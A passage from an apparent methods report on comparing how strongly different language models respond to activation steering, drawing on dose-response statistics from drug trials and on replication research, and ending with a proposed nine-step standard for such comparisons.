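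T = Σ cᵢȳᵢ / (s · √(Σ cᵢ²/nᵢ))

where cᵢ is the weight for dose i, ȳᵢ the average response of its group, nᵢ the number of patients in the group, and s the standard deviation within groups.

Bornkamp and colleagues demonstrate the method on data from 100 patients, with 20 on placebo and 20 on each of four doses: 0.05, 0.20, 0.60 and 1. They list four shapes, including a straight line and a log curve that climbs steeply at low doses and then slows. For those two shapes, the rule gives the following weights:

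| Dose | Weight for the straight line | Weight for the log curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (placebo) | −0.44 | −0.73 |
| 0.05 | −0.38 | −0.25 |
| 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

The straight-line contrast depends mostly on the highest dose, and the log contrast depends mostly on the gap between placebo and all the other groups. Suppose the group averages are 0.30, 0.56, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.98, which rise quickly and then slow. The log contrast is 0.55 and the straight-line contrast is 0.47, so the contrast designed for the right shape gives the stronger signal.

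The next table gives the results for the real data. The target is an improvement of 0.4 over placebo.

| Shape | T | Adjusted p-value | Estimated target dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log curve | 3.41 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Rise and fall | 3.20 | 0.002 | 0.28 |
| Straight line | 2.97 | 0.004 | 0.72 |
| Accelerating curve | 2.42 | 0.020 | 0.78 |

All four shapes pass, although at most one can be right. The contrasts are highly correlated (0.87 between the straight-line and log tests), so a curve that passes one test usually passes the other. Passing is good evidence that the response depends on the dose, but weak evidence for any particular shape. The estimated target dose varies more than fivefold between the shapes. The log curve fits best by the Akaike criterion and gives a target dose of 0.15, but reporting only that number would hide most of the uncertainty.

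An EC50 estimated from a short steering sweep has the same weakness. Five strengths may be enough to show that a vector works in a model but far too few to estimate how potent it is.

#### What the regulators made of it

The European Medicines Agency accepted the method in its *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod* (2014). It agreed that fitting a curve uses the data better than comparing each dose separately with placebo. Picking the dose with the best result also overstates that dose's effect, for the same reason that picking the best of many layers does. The opinion includes some rules of thumb from the applicants: four to seven active doses, spread over more than a tenfold range, and three to seven candidate curve shapes.

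For steering studies, the EMA's reservations about the method matter as much as its approval. A sample large enough to detect a dose response is usually too small to estimate the curve or choose a dose. The analysis still leaves uncertainty about the curve's shape, and even the applicants advise against extrapolating beyond the tested doses. The method also handles one outcome at a time, so it doesn't weigh benefit against harm. A steering study that used it would have to analyse coherence separately.

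A reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also found MCP-Mod adequate, but no better overall than other ways of fitting curves. The reviewer's main concern was that the method depends on the initial guesses about the curve's shape. In simulations with 75 patients per group, it detected a real dose response 72.8% of the time when those guesses didn't include the true shape, about 14 percentage points below its average for the other shapes.

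The missing shape explains only part of that drop. A likelihood-ratio test that assumes only that the response never falls as the dose rises detected the same curve 76.1% of the time, compared with about 88% for the other steadily rising curves. The curve was therefore harder for both methods to detect, and MCP-Mod did only about 3 points worse than the likelihood-ratio test. On the two curves that rose and then fell, MCP-Mod did 8 to 12 points better. Steering curves often fall at high strengths, which is a good reason to include a rise-and-fall shape when planning a steering sweep.

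Steering researchers may need the list of shapes more than drug developers do. The FDA reviewer cites an analysis in which one simple curve, the dose-response formula with k = 1, adequately described 32 of 33 drugs. No single shape has done that well for steering. The curve Pinto chose in advance fitted best in only one of five conditions.

MCP-Mod also doesn't test whether two models differ. If one model passes step 3 and another fails, the second may have a weaker response, noisier data or a curve shape that wasn't among the candidates. Comparing the models requires testing the difference between their curves.

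### Why cancer trials moved away from the highest tolerated dose

For decades, cancer researchers gave rising doses to small groups of patients until a set share had severe side effects, then used the highest dose below that limit, the maximum tolerated dose, in later trials. The FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) explains that this made sense for chemotherapy because more drug killed more tumour cells, the drugs also damaged healthy tissue, and patients with no good alternative accepted serious harm.

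Many newer drugs act on a specific molecular target, and their effect can level off well below the highest tolerated dose. In the dose-response formula with k = 2, a dose of three times the EC50 gives 90% of the maximal effect, and doubling that dose gives 97%. The extra 7 points could come with side effects that matter a great deal to the patient. People may take these drugs for years, so a mild side effect that hardly matters for a month can make them stop treatment.

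The old procedure also measured tolerance poorly. If a dose causes severe side effects in 40% of patients, about one in five groups of three patients will have none. The trials also followed patients only briefly, so they missed slower and milder harms.

The FDA started Project Optimus in 2021 to change how companies choose cancer doses. That year it gave early approval to sotorasib, for cancers with a particular mutation, at 960 mg a day. *Ignore at your own risk* (The Cancer Letter, 2023) reports that the FDA required a randomised comparison with 240 mg as a condition of full approval. The FDA's non-binding 2024 guidance recommends comparing several doses before approval, ideally in randomised parallel groups. The groups should be large enough to assess benefit and harm at each dose, but they don't have to be large enough to prove that one dose is better than another.

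In *Evaluating Early-Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 722 papers on methods for early cancer trials and found that about 68% proposed a new design. Despite the many proposed designs, a research project that the FDA began in September 2025 still lists the best way to choose a dose through randomised trials as an open question.

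In steering, the highest tolerated strength is still useful as the upper end of a sweep, because it limits how much efficacy anyone can measure. Comparing models only at that strength would repeat the mistake that Project Optimus is meant to correct. Two models might both have plateaued by then, which would hide any difference in potency. If one model's curve had already turned down, that model would look less steerable than it is.

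Dose-finding trials also differ in purpose. Drug developers have to choose a dose because a doctor eventually has to prescribe one, whereas researchers who compare models can publish both curves.

### When one ratio describes two drugs

Pharmacologists express a difference in potency as a ratio. If drug B always needs ρ times the dose of drug A for the same effect, then

f_B(ρd) = f_A(d) for every dose d

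On a logarithmic dose axis, B's curve is A's curve moved sideways by log ρ, so the two are parallel. *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy* calls this case central but rare.

For two curves with the same baseline and maximum, the dose-response formula shows how the ratio changes when the steepness differs. At a share p of the maximal effect,

ρ(p) = (EC50_B / EC50_A) · (p / (1 − p))^(1/k_B − 1/k_A)

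If k is the same in both, the exponent is zero and the ratio of the EC50s holds at every level of effect. Otherwise it holds only at p = 0.5.

Unequal maxima cause more trouble. Take the earlier pair of models that share an EC50 of 0.10 and k = 2 but have maximal effects of 80 points (A) and 40 points (B). The ratio of their EC50s is 1, but the ratio of the strengths they need for the same effect varies:

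| Effect | Strength needed in A | Strength needed in B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.038 | 0.058 | 1.5 |
| 20 points | 0.058 | 0.100 | 1.7 |
| 30 points | 0.077 | 0.173 | 2.2 |
| 39 points | 0.098 | 0.624 | 6.4 |
| 40 points or more | 0.100 or more | never reached | none |

*Additive Dose Response Models* makes the same point about drugs. When two drugs have different maximal effects, some doses of one have no equivalent dose of the other.

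Laboratories therefore require a check that the curves are parallel before they compare potency. *Testing S. sonnei GMMA with and without Aluminium Salt-Based Adjuvants*, a study of an experimental vaccine in mice, planned to make no potency comparison if the check failed.

The choice of test for parallel curves also matters. For a whooping cough vaccine component, the laboratory in *Development of an In Vitro Test Method* at first accepted two curves as parallel if a test found no significant difference between them and the ratio of their slopes was between 0.8 and 1.25. Noisy data pass such a significance test easily. The laboratory later switched to an equivalence test, in which the 90% confidence intervals for the ratios of the slopes and of the upper limits must both lie within set margins. Noisy data fail this test because their intervals are too wide. Steering researchers should prefer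 the equivalence test, since a short sweep with few prompts would pass almost any test for a significant difference.

They should not copy the laboratory's margins, though. The provisional margins for the upper limit were 0.50 to 2.00, so two curves could pass with maxima that differed by nearly a factor of two. As the table above shows, a single ratio describes such a pair badly.

These laboratories usually compare a new batch of a product with a reference batch. They expect parallel curves, so curves that aren't parallel suggest a problem with the batch or the test. Researchers have no similar reason to expect parallel curves from Llama and Qwen. For most pairs of models, there may be no single potency ratio, and researchers would then have to report the ratio at several levels of effect.

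### Head-to-head trials with unequal doses

The closest parallel to steering two models at one coefficient is a trial that gives one of two competing drugs a poor dose. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. They removed the drug names and doses from the abstracts of 30 industry-funded trials and asked two physicians which drug each abstract favoured. For 27 of the 30, the physicians chose the sponsor's drug, and trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid for them.

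Heres and colleagues then looked for explanations in the full reports, and unequal doses were among them:

- **Risperidone** worked best at about 4 to 8 mg a day, and higher doses added side effects without more benefit. Its manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some of its own trials, while several competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg.
- **Olanzapine** was often capped at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose.
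- **Clozapine** averaged under 400 mg in several trials, although patients who had not responded to other drugs often did well on 600 mg or more.

A comparator drug can do worse in a trial because its dose is too high or too low. A shared steering coefficient can likewise put one model at a disadvantage, by making it incoherent or by barely affecting it.

The speed at which doses are raised could also bias a trial. Risperidone and clozapine need a gradual increase, while olanzapine can start near its full dose, so in a short trial patients on olanzapine spend more time at an effective dose.

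Heres and colleagues say there is no proof that the doses caused the results, and that only repeating a trial without the suspected bias could test this. They read the reports knowing who the sponsors were, and they found problems with patient selection, statistics and selective reporting. Any of these could produce the same pattern. Similarly, nobody has matched the relative strength of steering in the Llama 2 models, so that comparison doesn't show that strength caused the difference between them.

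A later analysis suggests that better doses would remove some differences between drugs but not others. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants. Olanzapine still did better than four other drugs, including risperidone. Clozapine did better than risperidone only at doses above 400 mg a day, so a review of only low-dose trials would have missed its advantage. However, a meta-analysis can't fully correct the original trials, because it can only use the doses they tested.

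Unequal doses also occur in trials without a commercial sponsor. CATIE, a large publicly funded US trial of antipsychotics, drew the same criticism as the industry trials. According to MDedge's *CATIE's surprises*, patients on olanzapine typically took about 20 mg a day, generally considered equivalent to 160 mg of ziprasidone. Those on ziprasidone took about 113 mg, or 30% less. Some critics attributed olanzapine's better results to this difference in dose. Most comparisons of language models resemble CATIE more than the industry trials, because the researchers have no product to defend.

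Heres and colleagues suggest asking the maker of the competing drug to propose its dose. Interpretability researchers could easily copy this. A group that believes a model is hard to steer could let sceptics choose the layer, vector and range of strengths used to steer it.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The formal requirements of dose-finding methods are easy to meet. For MCP-Mod, the EMA allows "dose" to be any single continuous quantity whose values can be ordered and whose differences are meaningful. A steering coefficient qualifies within one model, as does relative strength. The layer doesn't qualify, because moving from layer 10 to layer 12 isn't necessarily a larger dose of anything, so researchers would have to fit a separate curve at each layer.

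Steering strengths are in several respects easier to compare than drug doses. A crossover trial gives each patient several doses in turn, which makes comparisons more precise, but its main weakness is that one dose can affect the response to the next. A model has no memory between separate runs, so a researcher can test every strength on the same prompts without this problem. Suppose a model refuses 50% of 200 requests at one strength and 60% at another. The standard error of the difference is about 5 points if the requests differ between strengths, but about 2 points if they are the same and 20 answers change to refusals while none change back.

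The basic version of MCP-Mod assumes that each dose went to different people, so a researcher who uses the same prompts at every strength needs a version that allows for repeated measurements. Running 200 prompts at ten strengths gives 2,000 answers from only 200 prompts, and the result may not carry over to other prompts.

Testing the same prompt at several doses also shows that prompt's individual curve, which a parallel trial can't. If every prompt flips abruptly from compliance to refusal but at a different threshold, the average curve will still rise gradually. A model with a low steepness k may therefore have more widely spread thresholds, even if none of its prompts responds gradually.

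Because a sweep harms nobody and takes little compute, researchers can test 20 strengths where a trial tests four doses. They can also keep increasing the strength until the text becomes incoherent, while a trial can't raise doses to a comparably harmful level in patients. With 20 points, they hardly need to assume the shape of the curve between them. MCP-Mod is more useful when each answer takes a lot of work to score, for example because people have to read it.

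Measuring doses in milligrams gives drug trials less of an advantage over interpretability research than it seems to, because a milligram of olanzapine is not equivalent to a milligram of ziprasidone. The criticism of CATIE therefore depends on a table of estimated equivalents. Milligrams make a dose of one drug reproducible, just as a raw coefficient makes a setting reproducible within one model.

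The same dose can also affect patients differently because it can produce very different concentrations in their blood. Relating the response to the concentration helps, but the FDA reviewer warns that patients are not assigned their concentrations at random, so a trait that raises the concentration may also change the response. Something similar can happen in steering, because tokens that get a weaker relative push from the same vector may also differ in other ways. Scaling the added vector to each token removes this problem, but medicine has no equally simple remedy.

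The analogy is weakest at zero and below. A drug's dose can't be negative, while many steering experiments run from suppression to promotion, with the unsteered model in the middle of the curve. The dose-response formula can't describe such a sweep, because with k = 2 it gives the same response at −0.1 as at 0.1. Researchers have to fit each direction separately or use a curve in log-odds that covers both. The potency ratio also needs a separate value for each direction, because negative strengths have no logarithm.

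Steering a model along a random direction of matched length is closer to a placebo than setting the steering strength to zero. Patients on a placebo go through everything except the active drug, whereas a model at zero strength is not disturbed. The random direction shows what adding any vector of that length does to the model.

Trials often include an established drug alongside the placebo. If neither the new drug nor the established one beats the placebo, the trial itself has probably failed. Comparative steering studies rarely have such a control, but adding a behaviour already known to steer well in each model would take little extra work. The sentiment vector happened to serve as one for Mistral in bamdad's test.

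Drug regulators can also withhold approval, but even that has not made good practice routine. Twenty years after E4, the EMA still described dose-finding practice as "repeatedly sub-optimal and inefficient", with too few doses over too narrow a range. Interpretability researchers have no regulator, so journals, conferences and reviewers would have to uphold any standard for steering studies by asking for the sweep.

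## What replication research adds

A researcher who runs a full sweep can still choose which readout, prompts and pair of models to report. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied such choices closely since the early 2010s, when researchers began to doubt many published findings in psychology.

### Undisclosed flexibility

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) reported that listening to a Beatles song makes people younger. They had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. Adjusted for their fathers' ages, the students' average age was 20.1 years for those who heard the Beatles and 21.5 for the others (p = 0.040).

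The data were real and the statistical test was legitimate, but this account omits that Simmons and colleagues recruited 34 students, played a third song to some of them, collected ten other measures, and checked the results after about every ten participants. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

They also simulated how often this freedom produces a significant result (p < 0.05) when there is no effect. A single analysis fixed in advance would produce one 5% of the time.

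| Choice left open | False positives |
|---|---|
| Use either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect depends on it | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| All four choices | 60.7% |

The four separate rates add up to only 41.5%. The combined rate is higher because the choices can be combined with one another, giving up to 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 analyses of the same data. In steering research, someone who tests three models and writes up whichever pair differs has much the same freedom as the fourth row describes.

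The 60.7% figure doesn't carry over to comparisons of models, because it assumes that there is no effect and that the researcher tries every analysis option. Llama and Qwen probably differ at least slightly on most measures, so flexible analysis is more likely to exaggerate a difference than to create one. Testing more prompts reduces chance errors but can't correct a mismatched setting, so with enough prompts, a mismatch produces a highly significant but misleading result.

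Simmons and colleagues propose that authors disclose every measure and condition, and report results without any exclusions or adjustments. They doubt that sharing data would be enough, since few readers will rerun an analysis and discover that the result depends on adjusting for fathers' ages. Open code in interpretability has the same limit, because it needn't include the settings a researcher tried and dropped.

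### Seventy teams, one dataset

Analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data even when nobody is trying to get a particular result. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 research teams the same brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions and answered yes or no to each. No two teams analysed the data the same way.

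For one hypothesis, 84.3% of the teams answered yes, and for each of three others only 5.7% did. For the remaining five, between 21.4% and 37.1% answered yes, so two randomly chosen teams would disagree between a third and almost half of the time.

The underlying brain maps agreed better than the answers did. For every hypothesis, a large group of teams had strongly correlated maps, and pooling the maps revealed significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. Different cut-offs for significance explained little of the conflict between answers, which varied about as much when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one cut-off and one definition of each region to all the maps. Small differences between maps were evidently enough to change whether a region counted as significant. Comparisons of models should therefore report the size of the difference and its uncertainty, not only whether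 the models differ, so that other researchers can pool the results.

Brain imaging involves unusually many steps, so it may be an extreme case. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently retested one claim from each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original effect to within 0.05 standard deviations, a strict margin, but 74% reached the same conclusion and 2% found the opposite effect. The direction of an effect was much more stable than its size. The direction of steering effects may be less stable, because changing the layer can reverse it.

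AI agents now make such studies easier to run. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had agents analyse three datasets in almost 5,000 runs. They told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, because analysts who seem to disagree may be estimating different things. For example, analysts asked "Which model is more steerable?" could seem to disagree because one compared EC50s and another compared the largest effects.

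The agents' conclusions still varied widely and depended on the prompt. Agents encouraged to search for support judged the hypothesis supported 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible. The prompt shifted the results even among analyses an AI auditor had accepted as valid. A group that delegates its sweeps to agents should therefore publish the prompts as well as the code.

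### When only one of two effects is significant

Suppose steering raises the refusal rate by 25 percentage points in model A and by 10 in model B, each with a standard error of 10. The effect is significant in A (p = 0.012) and not in B (p = 0.32), but this does not by itself show that steering works only in A.

That report would need a test of the difference, which is 15 points. Its standard error is

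√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1

The p-value is 0.29, and the 95% interval runs from about −13 to +43. The data are compatible with no difference, or even with a larger effect in B. The statisticians Gelman and Stern published this example in 2006. Born (2019), in *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”*, presents it to neuroscience students as a comparison of two drugs, and most of them vote that the first drug is significantly better.

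The problem also arises when the p-values aren't close to 0.05. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 from two identical experiments are only about 1.1 standard errors apart.

Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, looked for this error in 513 articles from five leading journals. Of the 157 articles that needed to compare two effects, 78 tested the difference between them and 79 made the error of comparing their significance levels instead. In about a third of those 79, the missing test would clearly have been significant, so the error did not matter. For the other 53 or so, the published information was not enough to tell.

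Cor and Sood (2022), in *Significant Error*, found no fall in citations to the 79 articles after Nieuwenhuis and colleagues pointed out the error. Only one of 97 later articles that cited the flawed ones mentioned a problem.

The same mistake is possible in steering studies. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, Gemma's gain was not statistically significant, although it was slightly larger than Qwen's. Anyone who sorted models by significance could have listed Gemma as unresponsive.

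The simple calculation above assumes that the errors in the two effects are independent, which they usually aren't when both models receive the same prompts. If ρ is the correlation between the models' effects from prompt to prompt, the standard error of the difference is

√(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ · s_A · s_B)

where s_A and s_B are the two separate standard errors. With ρ = 0.8, it falls from 14.1 to 6.3, and the same 15-point difference becomes significant (p = 0.018). Separate error bars for A and B can't show which case applies. Researchers need to subtract one model's effect from the other's for each prompt, then calculate the uncertainty of the average difference.

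### Building a multiverse

A multiverse analysis asks whether a difference between models depends on one researcher's choices. For steering, it could take five steps:

1. Fix the quantity to estimate, such as the difference between two models in the largest effect within a capability limit.
2. List the choices that remain open and the defensible options for each. Mahale took every option from published code, which leaves less room to invent convenient ones.
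3. Combine the options, leaving out combinations that are duplicates or make no sense.
4. Run both models through every combination and calculate the difference each time.
5. Plot the differences from smallest to largest, and mark below each one which options produced it.

The plot is called a specification curve. Two ways of building the vector, three rules for choosing the layer, two readouts, two capability limits and two coherence checks would give 48 specifications. If model A responds more strongly in 45 of them, the ranking hardly depends on these choices. If A leads when researchers measure probabilities but B leads when they measure logits, the marks below the curve will show it. The 48 results aren't independent, though, because they come from the same models and largely the same prompts.

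Each specification in the multiverse should include its own sweep of strengths, and strength should not be one of the options. The effect is supposed to change with strength, so treating strengths as interchangeable would make a dose-response curve look like instability.

The main objection to multiverses is that poor specifications can mislead. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* notes that the method assumes every pipeline is correct. Even experienced researchers can violate that assumption. For two of the nine brain-imaging hypotheses, seven teams' maps showed the opposite pattern to the main group's, and at least four of those teams had used a model that did not separate the effect of a possible gain from general activity during the task. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) likewise attribute some of the disagreement in such studies to avoidable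 pitfalls in *One data set, many analysts*.

Suppose model A leads in five of ten sound specifications and model B leads in the other five. Someone then adds 30 specifications that use the same raw coefficient in both models, and A leads in all of them because its residual stream has a smaller norm. A now leads in 35 of 40 specifications, or 88%, so an artefact looks like a robust finding. Adding specifications can also hide a real difference, for example if they use strengths too low to affect either model.

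The best protection is to settle the list of specifications before anyone sees the results, ideally with help from someone who expects the opposite outcome. Researchers can also drop any specification that doesn't reproduce an effect known to occur in both models. If an option remains disputed, they can plot the results with and without it.

A fixed list can also miss choices that matter. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' analyses did not fit their list of choices, and in one example an unlisted decision shifted the conclusion. In steering, few people would have thought to list whether padding tokens count towards the average length of the residual stream.

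### Registering the plan

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before running the experiment. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and decides whether to accept the paper before there are any results.

Bell and Kampman write that registered reports have increased the publication of null findings in psychology. This is good evidence that the format changes which results reach readers, but weaker evidence that it changes what a given experiment finds, because researchers who choose the format may also test riskier ideas.

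In steering research, planning in advance has at least exposed failures. For example, Pinto's prediction for a new model family failed, and so did the choice of curve. If Pinto had chosen the curve after seeing the results, readers would probably have seen only the best fit.

But a registered analysis is only one of many possible analyses. The 70 brain-imaging teams all tested hypotheses fixed in advance and still disagreed. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues expect preregistration to reduce researchers' freedom but not to prevent this variability, so they also recommend running several pipelines.

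Preregistration is also awkward for exploratory research, because nobody can name the best layer of an unfamiliar model beforehand. Bell and Kampman suggest registering the rule for choosing settings instead of the settings, or running preliminary experiments and keeping them clearly separate from the final test. Simmons and colleagues accept exploratory work if researchers label it as such or follow it with an exact replication of the analysis that worked. In steering, an exact replication takes little work, because a researcher can keep the settings fixed and run new prompts.

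Preregistration is also easier to abuse when experiments are quick to run. A psychologist who registers a study usually still has to recruit the participants, but anyone can download a public model, run a full sweep in an afternoon and register the plan the next day. A stronger test would apply the registered plan to a model released after the registration date.

### How many models make a sample

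A large sample of prompts is enough to test whether Llama-3.1-8B refuses more often under steering than Qwen2.5-7B. But testing more prompts on the same two checkpoints can't establish that Llama models in general refuse more often than Qwen models, because those checkpoints may not be typical of their families.

If a researcher tests m models from each family, with n different prompts for each model, the standard error of the gap between the families is

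√(2 · (σ_M²/m + σ_P²/(mn)))

σ_M is the standard deviation between models of one family, and σ_P is the standard deviation between answers from one model. Suppose σ_M is 10 percentage points and σ_P is 50, the value for a yes-or-no outcome that occurs half the time.

| Models per family | Prompts per model | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 14.3 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 200 | 6.7 |
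| 10 | 100 | 5.0 |

With one model per family, using a hundred times as many prompts barely reduces the standard error. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over five models halves it. A researcher who has one model per family and accounts only for variation between prompts would calculate a standard error of 2.2 and treat a 15-point gap as overwhelming evidence that the families differ, even though the gap is only about one true standard error. Even with five models per family, the 95% interval around a 15-point gap would just include zero, because so few models give only a rough estimate of σ_M.

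Wu and colleagues' interval for the trend with model size has this weakness, because it treats their five models as fixed.

A similar problem arises when several laboratories follow one protocol. *How strong is the rhythm of perception?*, a registered replication of a perception experiment, compares the teams with the strongest and weakest effects. Their results differed clearly (p = 0.0008), although picking the two extremes exaggerates the difference. If each team had worked alone, the two might have drawn opposite conclusions.

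Independent models are harder to find than independent prompts. Several sizes of Llama may share training data and methods, so five of them can provide less information than five independently trained models would. Some of the smaller sizes of Pythia, the open model family in which Trott traced attention heads, each have nine training runs that differ only in random seed. Measuring steering in all nine runs of one size would show how much small models can differ by chance alone. Larger models may vary by a different amount, but even a rough estimate would help researchers judge whether to attribute a gap between Llama and Qwen to their data or architecture.

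Prompts can overlap too. If 200 prompts come from ten templates and the answers within a template have a correlation of 0.2, they carry about as much information as 42 independent prompts. The steering vector also adds variation, since one built from new examples might steer better or worse. A study with one vector per model can't separate differences between the models from differences between the vectors, however many prompts it uses.

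## A proposed standard for comparative steering studies

The standard in this section is this report's own proposal. Nobody has adopted it or tested whether it leads to better conclusions, though most of its steps come from existing practice. It covers claims that one model responds more to steering than another, and it has nine steps:

1. State whether the claimed difference is one of potency, efficacy or mechanism.
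2. Check that each model's steering vector is stable.
3. Set limits on how much coherence and capability steering may cost.
4. Search the same range of depths and relative strengths in every model, using data reserved for selection.
5. Freeze the vector, layer, strengths and analysis code.
6. Run at least five nonzero strengths that bracket the EC50, on new prompts, with at least five random directions of matched length.
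7. Fit a curve for each model.
8. Test the difference between the models directly.
9. Repeat the comparison in a second unit and with a second readout.

### What to settle before the search

Different claims require different measurements. To claim that model B needs stronger steering, researchers need an EC50 from both models. To claim that B can't be moved as far, they need the largest effect within each model's limits. A claim about mechanism requires a further experiment, because models with different mechanisms can have the same curve. Luo and colleagues similarly split the claim that steering worked into separate claims and test each one in each model. In Qwen3-14B, for example, their vector shifted scores on new data but did not reliably change how many answers were correct.

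Researchers can check a steering vector's stability by splitting the examples in half, building a vector from each half and reporting the cosine between the two. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* suggests that about 150 examples are often enough, though it tested only one model. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) measured how stable each model's representation of a labelled contrast was on one part of the data, then tested steering on another part. Stability and steering effect had a rank correlation of 0.89 across 69 models on synthetic text, and of 0.96 and 0.97 across 35 models on two standard datasets.

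Researchers should check stability, but they should not drop models that fail the check. If unstable models are usually hard to steer, dropping them removes the models most likely to differ. Researchers should instead add examples until the cosine is high in both models. If one model never reaches a high cosine, they should report that and make no claim about its potency.

The limits could be 10% invalid answers and a loss of 3 percentage points on a capability test. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) used a similar limit when it steered 16 models to be more or less willing to act, for instance by calling a tool. It considered only strengths at which a model's ability to tell when it should act stayed within 25% of its unsteered value. For one Qwen3 model, no strength met this limit. A study should report such a result and keep the limit as it is, because loosening it for one model would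 make the comparison unfair.

Researchers also need a rule for scoring invalid answers. Lim and colleagues keep them in the total but never count them as successes. If steering turns 60 of 100 answers into nonsense and the other 40 are refusals, the refusal rate is 40% under this rule, but it would be 100% if the nonsense were left out.

### An equal search, then a freeze

An equal search has to try different raw coefficients in different models. Dalili and colleagues list the ranges that earlier work recommended for one steering method, which run from 3–4 in Mistral-7B to 20–23 in Falcon-7B. Strengths set relative to the stream's length are easier to share across models, but the range still has to be wide, because the best settings that Lim and colleagues found lay between 0.05 and 0.65 of that length.

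Five strengths of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 would cover that range. The spacing comes from toxicology, where researchers often run a rough range-finding test before the main experiment. *EthoCRED*, a guide to studies of how chemicals affect animal behaviour, gives the usual recommendation as a factor of about 3.2 between neighbouring concentrations.

The layers tested should cover most of the model's depth. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the best layers were 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5, but 35% to 52% of the way through the other three models. A search that stopped at the middle layer would have made Qwen2.5 look harder to steer than it is.

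For each model, researchers then choose the layer with the largest effect within the limits and freeze it, as *How Far Can You Steer?* froze its settings before the final test. A full capability test at all 40 combinations of layer and strength would take too long, so during the search they need to check only the share of invalid answers. Once the layer is fixed, they should run the capability test on selection data and set the highest tolerated strength before they see the final results.

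Researchers should also freeze the analysis code, after using made-up data to check that it can reach every conclusion it is supposed to reach. Pinto compared 299 registered decision rules with the code meant to apply them. For two rules in a study that was already complete, the code could not report any of the four registered outcomes, so neither rule could work as a test.

### The sweep and the curves

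The minimum of five strengths comes from Pinto's dose rule, which also requires a fourfold range. Eight strengths would be better. *MSstatsResponse*, a study of methods for measuring how drugs bind to proteins, fitted a standard S-curve to nine doses, then to five and to four. The confidence interval for the drug's potency became wider and less stable with fewer doses.

Five random directions, also Pinto's minimum, are enough to show roughly what any push of that length does to a model, but too few for a significance test by rank. A vector that is no better than a random one still has a 1 in 6 chance of beating all five. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 random directions. Luo and colleagues had this problem in an early run that used three kinds of control vectors, with 100 of each. Their threshold was 0.01, but the lowest p-value they could get after correcting for three comparisons was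 about 0.03.

Two easy checks help catch false nulls. The first is to run the steering code at a strength of zero and confirm that the output matches the unsteered model's exactly. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) did this and found no mismatches in 432 comparisons. The other is to count how many answers the steering changed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting this count beside every effect, so that readers don't mistake an intervention that did nothing for evidence that the model resists it.

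A strength that is too high can also produce a false null. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice*, strong steering pushed the model towards one answer letter, regardless of which option it stood for. The study had balanced which option got which letter, so the pushes cancelled out and the average effect looked like zero. The number of changed answers would still be high, which is another reason to report it.

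Researchers should list the candidate curve shapes in advance, as in MCP-Mod, and include one that rises and then falls. They should report an EC50 only if it lies inside the range they tested. *Assay Operations for SAR Support*, a chapter of the Assay Guidance Manual, has this rule for drug-screening laboratories, which report an estimate outside the range only as below the lowest concentration or above the highest.

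The same chapter allows laboratories to fix the top of a curve when the data don't reach it. In one of its examples, fixing the top at 100% more than doubles the estimated half-maximal concentration. Fixing the top may be reasonable when theory predicts its value. But in a comparison of two models, fixing both tops at 100% assumes that the models have the same efficacy, which may be what the comparison is meant to test.

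To test a difference in potency directly, researchers can draw a random sample of prompts with replacement, refit both models' curves to those prompts, and record the logarithm of the ratio of the EC50s. Repeating this a few thousand times gives an interval for the ratio. Both models should share each sample so that a difficult prompt affects both curves.

### A second unit and a second readout

Converting strengths from stream lengths to natural contrasts only relabels them, so it needs no new text. A more demanding alternative is to compare effects at equal side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did for different steering directions. They ran six strengths, measured how much steering at each strength changed next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences, and interpolated to find each direction's effect at the same amount of change. Their main result held when they allowed a quarter as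 much change or four times as much.

Adding a second readout, such as another answer format, often makes more difference. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) steered models towards judging answers correct, using the same direction for each answer format. Logits changed by 2.39 per unit of steering strength when the models answered yes or no, 1.30 when they answered A or B, and 0.46 when the two letters swapped meanings. Matched random directions had almost no effect in any format. A model that handles one answer format poorly could therefore look several times less steerable than another model.

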